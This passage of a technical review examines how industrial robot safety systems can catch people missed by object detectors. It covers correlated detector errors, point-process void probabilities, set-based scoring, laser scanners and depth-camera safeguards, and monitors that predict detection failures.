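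Gottschalk and colleagues measured ρ for pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters and tiny photographs. Training both networks on the same images gave a correlation of 0.71 on the letters and 0.73 to 0.74 on the photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to about 0.58 and 0.65. Using different architectures and starting values had almost no effect. An extra training objective that penalised shared errors could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Using views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, a stand-in for different sensors, helped more than the other measures but still left the networks far from independent.

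These are toy tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues note that the results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The results still show that independence can fail even when engineers separate everything they can. The correlation also varied with how uncertain the networks were about an image. Among the eighth of images on which both were most uncertain, ρ fell to between 0.23 and 0.45. Among those on which they were most certain, it was practically 1, but networks make so few mistakes on such images that this value is probably based on very little data.

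Evidence from real person detectors also supports this view. In Schwaiger and colleagues' experiment, the second Cascade R-CNN correctly raised an alarm on only 132 of the 3,903 images in which the first had missed somebody. Its high score threshold and the rule that ignores a person standing inside someone else's box partly explain this. But it also had the same design, labels and training images as the first detector, and evidently missed many of the same people.

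For the depth check, Liao and colleagues report how many objects the outlines matched, separately for those the detector found and those it missed. These counts determine the correlation between the two systems' misses.

| Driving scenes | Found by the detector: share the depth check also found | Missed by the detector: share the depth check found | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75% | 30% | 0.45 |
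| Artificial rain | 65% | 41% | 0.24 |
| Artificial sensor noise | 58% | 47% | 0.09 |
| Artificial snow | 36% | 35% | 0.01 |
| Night | 19% | 30% | −0.13 |

In ordinary scenes, the depth check found three quarters of the objects the detector had already found, but less than a third of those it had missed. Together, the two systems missed 36% of all objects, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is lower than for Gottschalk and colleagues' networks, perhaps because finding edges in a depth map is a different task from detecting objects. Some of the remaining correlation may come from distance, since the depth check is designed to favour nearby objects and detectors also do better on them.

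In snow, the errors became almost independent, but the check was so weak that it found only about a third of all objects. It missed 788 of the 1,211 objects that the detector missed. At night, the correlation was negative, yet the check found just 30% of the objects that the detector missed. So a low correlation is not enough, because the check also has to work well in the conditions where the detector fails.

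Some causes of misses affect nearly every system. *Detect2Rank* (2014) combined three earlier-generation detectors and found no improvement on the smallest objects, because all three mostly missed them. Using a different type of sensor may reduce the effect of such a shared cause. In *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), distance and apparent size affected camera-based pedestrian detectors more than those using lidar. However, that analysis concerned false detections, so it gives only an indirect reason to expect fewer shared misses.

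More checks also bring more false alarms. If the arm stops whenever any of five systems reports a person, it stops for the false detections of all five. Requiring two systems to agree would reduce these stops, but the arm would then not stop for a technician whom only one system had detected.

Engineers also can't easily prove that two systems fail independently. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, for a tolerable rate of one joint miss in a million, showing that the correlation is low enough would take at least 2.7 million labelled examples, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the combined system directly would take about 3 million examples without a single joint miss, so proving independence first would save little testing. Engineers can instead choose a check whose errors have different causes. A dark jacket and a kneeling posture make a person harder to see for a camera,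 and probably for a depth network that uses the same image, but they have no effect on a turnstile. The turnstile fails when two people go through together, which has little to do with how visible either of them will be behind the pedestal.

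## The view that emptiness itself must be predicted

A count at the door can reveal that someone is missing from the detector's list, but the controller has to decide whether a particular patch of floor is free. Every score belongs to a box, so the list contains nothing about a patch without one, however well the scores are calibrated.

A fourth view is that the network should predict emptiness directly. An engineer outlines a region of the image, and the network returns the probability that the region contains no object, called the void probability. The arm runs at full speed only while that probability is high enough. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025) built such a detector from a point process, a model that statisticians use for events scattered in space, such as cases of a disease on a map.

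### From boxes to an intensity

A point process treats each object as a point at the centre of its box. The box's width, height and class are "marks" attached to the point. For every pixel, the network predicts the width, height and class that an object centred there would have, together with an intensity, λ.

The intensity λ is the expected number of centres per unit of area, with the whole image counted as an area of 1. If λ is 5 throughout a region that covers 1% of the image, the expected number of centres there is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. Over a clearly visible person, the intensity forms a sharp peak with a total of about 1 expected centre. The network outputs the logarithm of λ, so the intensity can come close to zero but never reach it.

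The model assumes that the number of centres in a region follows a Poisson distribution. If Λ is the integral of the intensity over the region, the probability of exactly n centres is

P(n) = Λⁿ · exp(−Λ) / n!.

The training loss follows from this assumption. Imagine the image cut into cells so small that none can hold two centres. A cell of area a contains a centre with probability λa, and no centre with probability 1 − λa, which is very nearly exp(−λa). Multiplying these probabilities over all cells gives the likelihood of the centres that the annotators marked. Its negative logarithm, without a constant that doesn't affect training, is

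loss = ∫ λ(x) dx − Σ ln λ(xᵢ),

where the integral covers the whole image and the sum runs over the marked centres xᵢ. The first term penalises intensity everywhere, and the second rewards it at the marked centres. Riedlinger and colleagues derive the same loss more rigorously, by comparing the process with a reference process whose intensity is 1 throughout. They then add the error in width and height and an ordinary classification loss.

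A small example shows why this loss should produce calibrated probabilities. Suppose the training set contains 100 images of a dim corner that the network cannot tell apart, and annotators marked a person in five of them. The total loss for the corner is 100Λ − 5 ln Λ, apart from terms that don't depend on Λ. It is lowest at Λ = 0.05, the fraction of images in which they marked a person.

### From an intensity to a void probability

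Setting n to zero in the Poisson formula gives the void probability of a region A:

P(A is empty) = exp(−∫ λ(x) dx), with the integral taken over A.

The dim corner's integral of 0.05 gives a void probability of 95.1%, and the corner was empty in 95 of its 100 images. A void probability of 99.9% requires an integral of about 0.001. Even 99.9% may be too low for a robot. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and if the region had a void probability of 99.9% in every image, about 36 of them would show a person there.

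The integral over the whole image is the expected number of objects, and the detector uses it in place of a score threshold and non-maximum suppression. The detector takes peaks from highest to lowest, up to a count set by the expected number, and blanks out a 32-by-32-pixel square around each before finding the next.

If the technician is alone in the room and the intensity around her adds up to only 0.22, the expected count rounds to zero and the detector draws no box. But the probability that the region around her is empty, called the void probability, is only exp(−0.22), or about 80%. The remaining 20% chance that the region is occupied gives the controller a reason to slow the arm.

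A region without a centre may still contain part of a person. Someone standing next to it can have an arm inside it while the centre of his box lies outside. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore derive a stricter version, in which no box may touch the region:

P(no box touches A) = exp(−∫ λ(x) · q(x) dx).

The integral now covers the whole image, and q(x) is the probability that a box centred at x reaches into A. To calculate q(x), the model treats the predicted widths and heights as uncertain, with a spread σ that the researchers estimate from the network's errors.

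Suppose the region is 100 pixels wide and a colleague's centre lies 100 pixels to the left of the region's centre. His box touches the region only if it is at least 100 pixels wide. If the network predicts a width of 90 pixels with a σ of 10, the probability of this is ½ · exp(−1), or 18%. If his box and the region overlap in height and the intensity around his centre adds up to 1, he alone lowers the void probability to 83%. In the simpler version, he has no effect on the void probability, which could still be 99.9%.

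(As printed, the paper's expanded formula for the stricter version leaves out centres inside the region. They should count in full, since a box always covers its own centre, and the paper's general definition does include them.)

The Poisson assumption overstates the chance that a region is empty when it contains a person who is easy to see. If all 100 images of a region contained exactly one person, the loss would be lowest at Λ = 1, which gives a void probability of exp(−1), or 37%, even though the region was never empty. A controller that requires 99.9% would still stop the arm, and the distortion nearly disappears when Λ is small. But it may explain some of the error that Riedlinger and colleagues found in the middle of the probability range. They suspect that the network used part of its capacity to predict counts other than zero.

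### Tests on streets, drones and small robots

The researchers used the new loss to train three networks originally designed for semantic segmentation: DeepLabv3+, HRNet and SegFormer. Most of their results come from Cityscapes, with 2,975 street images for training and 500 for testing. They also used aerial photographs from VisDrone and images from TiROD, which a small robot recorded near the ground in offices, laboratories and gardens.

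They placed 50 random rectangles of a fixed area in each test image and compared the void probabilities with the annotations. They summarised the result as an expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped the rectangles by predicted probability, measured the gap in each group between the average prediction and the share that was actually empty, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Zero is perfect, and 0.08 means an average gap of eight percentage points.

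The comparison model was an ordinary segmentation network of the same design. Its probability that a rectangle was free was the product of the "road" probabilities of all the pixels inside. The table shows the errors on Cityscapes for rectangles of 1,000 pixels, along with the mean average precision (mAP) of the point process detector's boxes.

| Network | Segmentation | Point process, no centre in region | Point process, no box touches region | mAP |
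|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.2245 | 0.0029 | 0.0842 | 49.4 |
| HRNet | 0.1443 | 0.0019 | 0.1050 | 55.5 |
| SegFormer | 0.0593 | 0.0018 | 0.0737 | 51.0 |

The centre version did well at every size from 250 to 10,000 pixels, with errors between 0.0006 and 0.0164. The stricter version did much worse, with errors between 0.048 and 0.122. On TiROD, the dataset most like a workshop, its error rose from 0.094 at 250 pixels to 0.178 at 5,000. On VisDrone it reached 0.234 for the smallest rectangles. A robot needs the stricter version, because its arm can hit a person's shoulder as well as the centre of their bounding box. But a controller can't apply a 99.9% limit to probabilities that are wrong by 5 to 23 percentage points on average.

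The new detector also finds objects less accurately than established ones. On Cityscapes, Faster R-CNN reached an mAP of 59.3, and CenterNet, which also detects objects by their centres, reached 57.1. Riedlinger and colleagues don't claim to match them, and point out that engineers have refined those designs over several generations. The new detector is slower too. The DeepLabv3+ version processed 16.2 images a second, against 29.4 for a Faster R-CNN of similar size. The HRNet version was only slightly slower than its Faster R-CNN counterpart, at 15.4 against 16.4.

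### What a small calibration error can hide

The segmentation column and the centre column appear to define a free region differently. For the segmentation network, a rectangle is free only if every pixel in it is road. For the point process, a rectangle is free if it contains no object's centre, so wall or sky can count too. The gap between 0.2245 and 0.0029 therefore reflects differences in the difficulty of the two tasks as well as in the quality of the two models.

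Small random rectangles also rarely contain a centre, so any model that predicts emptiness almost everywhere will look well calibrated. Riedlinger and colleagues don't report how often the rectangles were empty, but their results for 1,000-pixel rectangles give a good indication. Faster R-CNN and CenterNet both had a calibration error of 0.9915, close to the worst possible value.

Neither detector outputs a void probability, so the researchers computed one from the scores. They treated the scores much like the pixel probabilities of a segmentation network and multiplied them over the rectangle. If each of 1,000 pixels is 99.9% likely to be free, the product is only 37%, and at 99% per pixel it is 0.004%. The product is therefore practically zero for almost any rectangle. If it were zero everywhere, the calibration error would equal the share of empty rectangles, which would explain why two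 different detectors got the same figure to four decimals. That share would be 99.15%, and the remaining 0.85% would correspond to about 18 road users per 1,024 by 2,048 pixel image, which is plausible for city traffic.

The results of correcting the probabilities afterwards fit this explanation. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so it cannot raise a probability from below 50% to above it. Because the products started near zero, the lowest error it could reach was 0.4915, and it reached 0.5435. Platt scaling, which can also shift all the log-odds upwards, reduced the error to 0.0023.

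An error of 0.9915 therefore means that the product is extremely underconfident about emptiness, and the paper's appendix confirms this by calling such values "vast under-estimations". The introduction, however, describes detectors as often overconfident in treating a place without a detection as safe. Both statements can be true because they describe different ways of using a detector. A controller is overconfident if it treats an empty list of detections as certainty that a place is empty, but the experiment measures only the multiplied scores, which no robot controller has a reason to use.

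Random rectangles could hardly have exposed the overconfidence anyway. If 99.15% of them are empty, a program that ignored the image and always answered "100% empty" would have a calibration error of 0.0085. One that always answered 99.15% would have an error of about zero, lower than any network in the table. Platt scaling presumably made Faster R-CNN output little more than this constant, yet its error of 0.0023 is lower than the 0.0029 of the point process with DeepLabv3+. Only about 210 of the 25,000 test rectangles would have contained a centre, too few to check a prediction of 99.9% empty with any precision.

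Riedlinger and colleagues object that Platt scaling must be fitted to one rectangle size and fails at others. This gives the point process a real advantage, because a controller may have to check a small gap at one moment and half the room at the next. But their claim that rescaled segmentation networks remain at least ten times worse is too strong. At 1,500 pixels, Platt scaling reduced SegFormer's segmentation error to 0.0095, about 3.5 times the point process's 0.0027.

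The paper attributes the failure of multiplied scores to the assumption that pixels are independent, but a Poisson process makes the same assumption. Given the image, the counts in two separate regions are independent, so the probability that both are empty is the product of their void probabilities. The two methods differ in what the number at each pixel means. In a segmentation network, uncertainty about one person can appear at all 10,000 pixels the person covers, and the product counts it each time. In a point process, the person has a single centre, and an uncertain centre adds its 0.05 to the integral once, however many pixels share it. At a higher resolution, the segmentation product has more factors and gets smaller, while the integral stays the same because each pixel's share of the intensity shrinks.

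The intensity carries information about where objects are, since a detector that always produced the same output couldn't reach an mAP of 49 to 55. But a better test for the workshop would place the regions beside people the detector had missed and measure how often a region with a void probability above 99.9% contained somebody.

### Scoring the whole set of objects

A Poisson process can't express certainty that exactly one person is present, but it can be combined with a model that can. Hess, Petersson and Svensson (2022), in *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction*, treat a detector's entire output as one probability distribution over sets of objects. A set may be empty, or contain one person at a certain place, or two people and a dog. Their method works with existing detectors that also estimate how uncertain each box's position is.

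Each box is modeled separately, with a probability r that its object exists and a distribution over the object's position. A box can represent at most one object, so it represents none with probability 1 − r. Once the true set of objects is known, the detector's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that set. Suppose the detector has a single box, on the technician, with r = 0.22. Ignoring position, the penalty is −ln 0.22, or 1.51, when she is there, and −ln 0.78, or 0.25, when the room is empty.

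Such a penalty is a proper scoring rule, so a detector gets the lowest average penalty by giving its true probabilities. If a person is present in 22% of images like this one, the average penalty is 0.53 with r at 0.22, 0.59 with r at 0.10, and 0.69 with r at 0.50. Mean average precision is not a proper scoring rule. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

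With several objects and boxes, nobody can say which box belongs to which object. Hess and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of the possible pairings, including only the 25 most likely to save time. In one of their examples, the transformer detector DETR put two boxes on the same person, a badly fitting one with a score of 0.96 and a well-fitting one with a score of 0.4. An evaluation that keeps only confident boxes would record a large position error. The set-based score takes both boxes into account, and the pairing with the lower-scoring box was the more likely one.

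If three people are present and the detector misses one, producing only two boxes, the model gives a set of three a probability of zero, since no box can stand for two people. The negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so one such image would make the average penalty infinite, however well the detector did on the other images.

Hess and colleagues solve this by adding a Poisson process for the objects that the detector has not properly found. They build its intensity from the weakest boxes, those with r below 0.1:

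λ(y) = Σ rᵢ · pᵢ(y),

where pᵢ(y) is the probability density that box i assigns to an object with the class and position y. A Poisson process gives every number of objects some probability, so an object that no ordinary box can account for now costs −ln λ(y) instead of infinity. The cost is smaller if a weak box lies near the object and larger if the detector had nothing there. The detector also pays the integral of λ for every image, which stops it from lowering the cost of misses by spreading a high intensity everywhere.

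This makes the discarded scores a prediction about misses, because the integral of λ is the detector's predicted number of poorly detected objects in an image. That number can be compared with the number of objects that had to be explained by the Poisson process. Hess and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their COCO results include the figures needed for it. They tested three detectors before and after fine-tuning them on the set-based score. Before fine-tuning, DETR and Faster R-CNN had learned their position uncertainty with the energy score, and RetinaNet had learned it with a log-likelihood calculated for each box separately.

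| Detector | Fine-tuned on the set-based score | Poorly detected objects expected per image | Objects explained by the Poisson process per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | no | 1.46 | 0.67 |
| DETR | yes | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| RetinaNet | no | 2.91 | 0.11 |
| RetinaNet | yes | 0.98 | 1.62 |
| Faster R-CNN | no | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Faster R-CNN | yes | 1.30 | 2.29 |

After fine-tuning, all three detectors underestimated the number of these objects, DETR by a factor of more than five. The fine-tuning left out the Poisson process, so it didn't train them to model their own misses. Faster R-CNN matched closely before fine-tuning, but the researchers had to exclude detections whose penalty was still infinite, which makes the match less impressive. In practice, the Poisson process doesn't always keep the penalty finite.

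Fine-tuning lowered the average penalty of Faster R-CNN from 140.5 to 117.8, the best result of all. However, its mAP fell from 37.3 to 32.6, and it left more objects to the Poisson process than any other version. A detector can get a better proper score despite missing more objects if it describes its uncertainty well enough. Hess and colleagues therefore suggest that a version of RetinaNet trained with the energy score may be preferable when the priority is to find as many objects as possible.

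The penalty itself requires annotations, so it can serve in training and testing but not as an alarm. The distribution behind it is available for every image, however, and it yields a void probability, which the paper doesn't calculate:

P(A is empty) = Π (1 − rᵢqᵢ) · exp(−∫ λ(y) dy).

Here qᵢ is the probability that the object of box i lies in A, the product runs over the ordinary boxes, and the integral covers the objects that would lie in A. For a clearly visible person with r at 0.99, the probability that A is empty is 1%, whereas the Poisson process alone would give 37%. For the technician at 0.22, with ten stray boxes of 0.01 in the same region, it is 71%. But the formula is sensitive to duplicates. If the detector puts two more boxes on her, each at 0.20, the result falls to 45%, because the model treats them as two more possible people. That errs on the safe side, but it would also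 stop the arm for the clusters of weak boxes that detectors produce on coats and chairs.

### An empty image region and an empty floor

A void probability depends on the images the network was trained on. If the workshop buys black overalls unlike anything in those images, the intensity over a person wearing them may be close to zero. The void probability would then be 99.9%, as it is for bare floor. Riedlinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model covers only uncertainty in the data, from causes such as poor light or partial occlusion, not uncertainty about scenes unlike the training images. They suggest combining it with methods that estimate this second kind of uncertainty.

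They tried one such method, training five networks from different starting values and averaging their intensities. This raised the mAP from an average of 51.5 for the single networks to 54.3, but the calibration error of the stricter version stayed at about 0.10. The networks' outputs differed mostly around the centres of visible objects, as they do across repeated runs of an ordinary detector.

The model also learns from annotated boxes, so its void probability is the chance that an annotator would have marked nothing in the region. Annotators can't mark a person who is completely hidden, so the network learns to predict a low intensity wherever people are out of sight. For the area behind a large cabinet, the void probability could be very well calibrated against the annotations and still not indicate whether someone is standing there.

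Even in a well-lit, familiar room, an area of the image does not correspond exactly to an area of the floor. Suppose the camera hangs 5 metres above the floor. A pedestal 1 metre high, with its far edge 3 metres to the side of the camera, hides a wedge of space behind it that is 1 metre high at the pedestal and 0.75 metres deep at the floor. Most of a kneeling technician fits into this wedge. The head of a man who is 1.8 metres tall and stands 3 metres to the side appears over a spot on the floor 4.7 metres to the side. An engineer who wants to protect an area of floor must therefore outline everything in the image that a body standing there could cover, and treat the hidden wedge separately because no pixel shows it.

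### Protective devices that require evidence of free space

Engineers faced the same problem long before they used neural networks. A light curtain has a row of infrared transmitters on one side of an opening and a row of receivers on the other. The machine it guards may run only while the receivers get every beam. A missing signal is treated as danger, so the machine stops whether the cause is a hand in the opening, dirt on a lens, a broken cable or a power cut.

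Safety laser scanners only partly follow this principle. SICK's *Operating Instructions S3000 Safety laser scanners* (2025) describes a widely used type, which uses a rotating mirror to send short infrared pulses across an angle of 190 degrees and calculates the distance to each object from the time its echo takes to return. An engineer draws a protective field of up to 7 metres around the machine. When an echo comes from inside the field, the scanner switches off its safety outputs and the machine stops.

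In this basic mode, an object that returns no echo doesn't stop the machine, and the manual warns that the scanner cannot detect transparent objects. To compensate, the scanner checks whether dirt has built up on its front screen. It can also monitor a known contour, such as the floor below a scanner pointed straight down, and it switches off if the contour changes. This gives positive evidence of free space, because the light must have crossed the field to reach the floor and come back. The manual requires a monthly test in which a specialist interrupts the field at several points and moves a test object along the edge of any monitored contour.

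SICK rates the scanner for safety functions up to performance level d, which in the machine-safety standard ISO 13849 corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The rating applies to equipment failures, so it doesn't cover a person outside the protective field, and engineers often draw that field incorrectly. DGUV's *Using laser scanners* (2015) is a study of scanners on transport vehicles by the German accident insurers' research institute. Measurement error leaves a strip along the boundary of every field unprotected, so engineers have to add a margin. The study found that users often ignored this requirement. Where they drew the field too close to a wall or a shelf, the scanner sometimes detected the surroundings and stopped the vehicle unnecessarily.

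A scanner of this kind watches only one plane. Veo Robotics, an American company, extended the idea to the whole space around an industrial robot with a system called FreeMove, which uses depth cameras. Clara Vu, the company's chief technology officer, explained in The Robot Report why the usual division of space into empty and occupied is unsafe. These cameras need some reflected light, and dark fabric may reflect too little, so the legs of someone in dark jeans can be missing from the data. FreeMove therefore assigns every volume of space to one of three states:

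1. Empty, if a sensor can see something behind it.
2. Occupied, if a sensor gets a reflection from it.
3. Unknown, if there is no reflection and no sensor can see through it.

The system treats unknown space as occupied until it has evidence that the space is empty. It also treats space that no sensor can see as occupied, such as the far side of a workpiece in the robot's grip, because a person might be reaching into it.

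FreeMove also doesn't have to recognise people, which is the task the person detector fails at. It treats any object large enough to contain a human as a human, unless an engineer has registered it beforehand as a workpiece. The technician's dark jacket and unusual posture would make no difference, because her body would hide the floor behind her from the sensors and the space she fills could not count as empty. *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove*, an article by Robotics 24/7, reports that the testing organisation TÜV Rheinland certified the system to ISO 13849. The warehouse automation company Symbotic bought FreeMove and most of Veo's other assets in August 2024 (Symbotic, 2024).

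The rule reduces the robot's working time, because the robot must also keep its distance from space that might contain a person. If someone can walk at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to react and stop, that person covers 0.8 metres before it stops. Any hidden space within that distance, plus the arm's own travel and a margin for error, prevents the arm from running at full speed even when the room is empty. The wedge behind the pedestal would have this effect all day. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) considered stopping the robot whenever an obstacle blocked even part of one sensor's view. They concluded that this would "greatly diminish" its ability to work alongside people. Instead, working at NIST, the American standards institute, they added monitoring of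 blocked views to a system that tracks people with several laser scanners.

Adding sensors reduces the hidden space. Intel says up to eight depth cameras surround a single FreeMove robot. In the workshop, it might be cheaper to move the pedestal or close the gap behind it with a panel so that nobody can get in. Objects in plain view also cause needless stops. A trolley left beside the arm counts as a person until someone moves it, and so does the coat on its hook if it is large enough and within reach.

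An engineer could combine the two approaches by measuring which parts of the room are visible and using a void probability only there. The arm could then keep running beside a trolley that the network recognises with high confidence. The rule for unknown space would still apply in the hidden wedge, because the image contains no evidence that a network could use about what is there.

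## Whether dangerous misses look confident

A warning threshold, an uncertainty map or a void probability can reveal a missed person only if the detector gave some weight to a person being there. Zimmermann and colleagues describe silent failures in which detectors "confidently return empty results despite objects present", so the outputs would show little sign of the person. If most dangerous misses are like this, turnstiles and extra sensors are a better investment than methods that rely on the detector's own outputs.

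"Confident" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The detector may score the person's location firmly as background, for example giving the kneeling technician 0.002 for person instead of 0.22. It may give high scores to the other objects in the frame, so that its output looks reliable. Or the image may be clear and similar to the training images, which gives no reason to expect a miss. A miss can be confident in one sense without the others, as with the technician, whose score of 0.22 in a bright, familiar room makes her a confident miss only in the third sense.

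### The score where the person stands

Miller and colleagues attributed most misses to background classification, but they showed only that every target class had scored below 0.3, not how far below. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) give a better idea in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, where they counted misses at score thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. To test whether posture affects detection, they ran eight detectors on 34,720 street images from 31 European cities, containing 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall.

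At a threshold of 0, every box in the detector's output counts, so a pedestrian missed there has no matching box at any score. The differences between the miss rates at different thresholds give a rough distribution of scores. The table groups the pedestrians each detector missed at a threshold of 0.5 by the score of their best matching box.

| Detector | Miss rate at 0.5 | No matching box | Best box below 0.25 | Best box from 0.25 to 0.5 |
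|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 8.1% | 15% | 54% | 31% |
| F2DNet | 20.1% | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| YOLOv12-X | 27.5% | 20% | 49% | 31% |
| YOLOv12-S | 31.3% | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| YOLOv12-S, fine-tuned on pedestrians | 33.6% | 10% | 58% | 32% |
| CSP | 35.8% | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| ALFNet | 43.9% | 16% | 61% | 22% |
| MGAN | 44.4% | 34% | 60% | 6% |

Between 10% and 35% of the missed pedestrians had no matching box, so no threshold could have recovered them. A larger group had a box that scored below 0.25. With only four thresholds, a technician whose box scored 0.22 would fall in the same group as one whose box scored 0.002.

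The detectors also differ widely. A warning threshold of 0.25 would have recovered 43% of the pedestrians F2DNet missed at 0.5, but only 6% of those MGAN missed. MGAN gives few people a mid-range score, so its miss rate rises only from 41.9% to 47.0% as the threshold goes from 0.25 to 0.75, while F2DNet's rises from 11.4% to 39.5%. Both are specialised pedestrian detectors tested on the same people, so how confident a miss looks depends partly on how the detector distributes its scores, not just on how hard the person is to see.

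Training can change this too. Khoshkdahan and colleagues fine-tuned the small YOLOv12 model on CityPersons, another set of street scenes with annotated pedestrians. The share of pedestrians without any matching box fell from 5.9% to 3.4%, but the miss rate at a threshold of 0.25 rose from 19.8% to 22.9%. The fine-tuned model put boxes on more pedestrians but scored more of them below 0.25. An engineer who compared the two versions only at that threshold would see the rise in misses but not the drop in pedestrians without a box.

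The column of people without a matching box may leave out some people who belong there and include others who don't. *TIDE* (2020) warns that many detectors output large numbers of low-scoring boxes, because COCO's rules allow 100 per image and extra boxes can raise the benchmark score. One of these boxes, scored at 0.003, may cover a missed person almost by chance, and the column would then leave out someone whom no practical threshold could recover. The column could also include people the detector did score, because duplicate removal may have deleted a good box on someone standing close to another person. Khoshkdahan and colleagues show how many people a lower threshold could recover but don't report how many false boxes each threshold let through.

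### When several networks miss the same person

Disagreement between several networks may not expose these misses, because the usual way of measuring it starts from the boxes a detector reports.

*GroupEnsemble* (2026) describes the procedure that first applied sampled predictions to object detection. The engineer collects the detections from each run and groups their boxes into clusters. The spread of a cluster shows how uncertain that object's position is. Only boxes that score above the threshold are collected, so a person whom every run misses has no cluster and no uncertainty value, even if her scores varied between 0.02 and 0.28 from run to run.

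Combining separate detectors has a similar limit, which Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, express with two measures. They define an error as either a missed object or a false detection. For each image, they calculate the share of objects on which every detector makes an error, and the share on which at least one does. They average both over all images and subtract the results from 1:

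- Coverage = 1 − the average share of objects that every detector gets wrong.
- Certainty = 1 − the average share of objects that at least one detector gets wrong.

In their example, an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detectors find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of the combined system lies between these two values under any voting rule. Accepting every box that either detector reports would recover the bicycle, but no voting rule can recover an object that both detectors miss, such as the dog.

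This upper limit assumes that the detectors vote only with the boxes they report. If five detectors each gave the technician a score of 0.22, all five would return an empty list, but a system that also pooled their discarded scores could still raise an alarm. If all five gave her 0.002, pooling would not help either. Whether an ensemble helps with a silent miss therefore depends on the scores its detectors assign at the person's location.

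The little evidence on this isn't encouraging. The small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested made few errors with high certainty, but they nearly always shared them. For real detectors, *COCO-O* (2023) describes images in which a person easily recognises the objects but most detectors fail. Many of these show cartoon characters, which count as people in that benchmark but will seldom appear in workshop footage. Others have severe haze, blur, very poor light or an unusual perspective. These examples show that different detectors share misses, but not whether the shared misses have firm background scores.

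### High scores elsewhere in the frame

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues found that the highest score in a frame was a worse guide than chance to whether the detector had missed something. A monitor that raises an alarm when a frame's scores are low may therefore raise none when the detector gives eight vehicles high scores but misses the pedestrian between them. A driver who sees those vehicles marked on the car's display may also assume that it has found the pedestrian.

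They ran CenterPoint, a detector that looks for objects in laser scans, unchanged on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, annotated twice a second. They counted only road users in the car's path, up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A frame was a failure if at least one of these road users had no detection of the same class within 3 metres. Detections needed a score of only 0.1 to count, yet 918 of the 6,019 test frames (15.25%) were failures.

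In each of these failures, no box of the right class scoring above 0.1 was close enough to the road user to count as a detection, so a warning threshold of 0.1 would have caught none of them. The label covers vehicles as well as people and treats a badly placed or wrongly classified box as a miss, so it doesn't give a rate of silent misses.

The simplest monitor in the comparison used the highest score in the frame and treated a low value as a sign of failure. Another averaged this highest score over four frames. A third measured how far the detector's activations were from those in frames without a miss, using the 50 nearest examples. The remaining monitors were small trained networks. For these, Yatbaz and colleagues summarised every channel in up to three of the detector's layers by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. Each network received these summaries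 for one frame or for the last four, which span 1.5 seconds, and predicted whether the current frame was a failure.

| Basis of the alarm | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low top score, one frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Low top score, average of four frames | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance from frames without a miss | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Trained network, three layers, one frame | 0.679 | 82.6% |
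| Trained network, three layers, four frames | 0.692 | 82.7% |
| Trained network, two earlier layers, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Trained network, two earlier layers, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

An AUROC of 0.436 means that frames with a miss tended to have a slightly higher top score than frames without one. At the threshold that worked best on separate validation frames, the alarm sounded on 98.4% of frames with a miss and 99.0% of frames without one.

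Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames with a miss contain more objects, and this would be enough to produce the effect. Suppose each object the detector finds has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.9. With three objects in the frame, the chance that at least one does is 27%. With twelve, it is 72%, and there are also more objects to miss. The top score would then be high because the street is busy, regardless of how the detector processed the pedestrian. The paper doesn't test this explanation, which would require comparing frames with the same number of objects.

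If the explanation is right, the result is mainly a warning against using the highest score. Other summaries of the reported scores, such as Park and colleagues' average or the score-based baseline in *LFA*, do better. So the scores of the objects a detector finds can carry information about the ones it misses, although the highest score, which comes from the most obvious object in the scene, carries almost none.

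The best trained monitor had an AUROC of 0.704, only modestly better than guessing. Its false-alarm rate was 23.9% when it caught half of the failures, 50.2% when it caught 80%, and 64.2% when it caught 90%. At the 80% level, it would have caught 734 of the 918 failures in the test set and raised about 2,560 false alarms. To catch 99% of failures, every version had to raise an alarm on at least 91.9% of the frames without a failure. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one signal among several rather than as a standalone alarm.

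Adding earlier frames helped a little. With the two earlier layers, it raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704 and lowered the false-alarm rate at 80% recall from 53.5% to 50.2%. At a fixed alarm threshold of 0.5, the four-frame version caught fewer failures than the single-frame version (66.1% against 73.5%) but had a lower false-alarm rate (37.0% against 47.3%). Most of the benefit came from the first additional frame. In the three-layer version, windows of two to eight frames gave AUROCs within 0.005 of each other.

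The monitor could also predict failures ahead of time, with an AUROC of 0.697 at half a second and 0.668 at two and a half seconds. Some of this performance may arise because when the detector misses a car, it is often still missing it half a second later. The network itself takes only 0.159 milliseconds to run on an ordinary processor, not counting the time needed to extract and summarise the activations.

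These figures come from one detector and one dataset. The paper's measure of random variation covers repeated training but not a different choice of scenes. The paper also has no baseline that counts objects, so the monitor may partly be recognising busy streets.

The technician is often the only person in the workshop. If the detector misses her, its list is empty, so there are no other scores that could look reassuring or worrying.

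### Ordinary images and people in plain view

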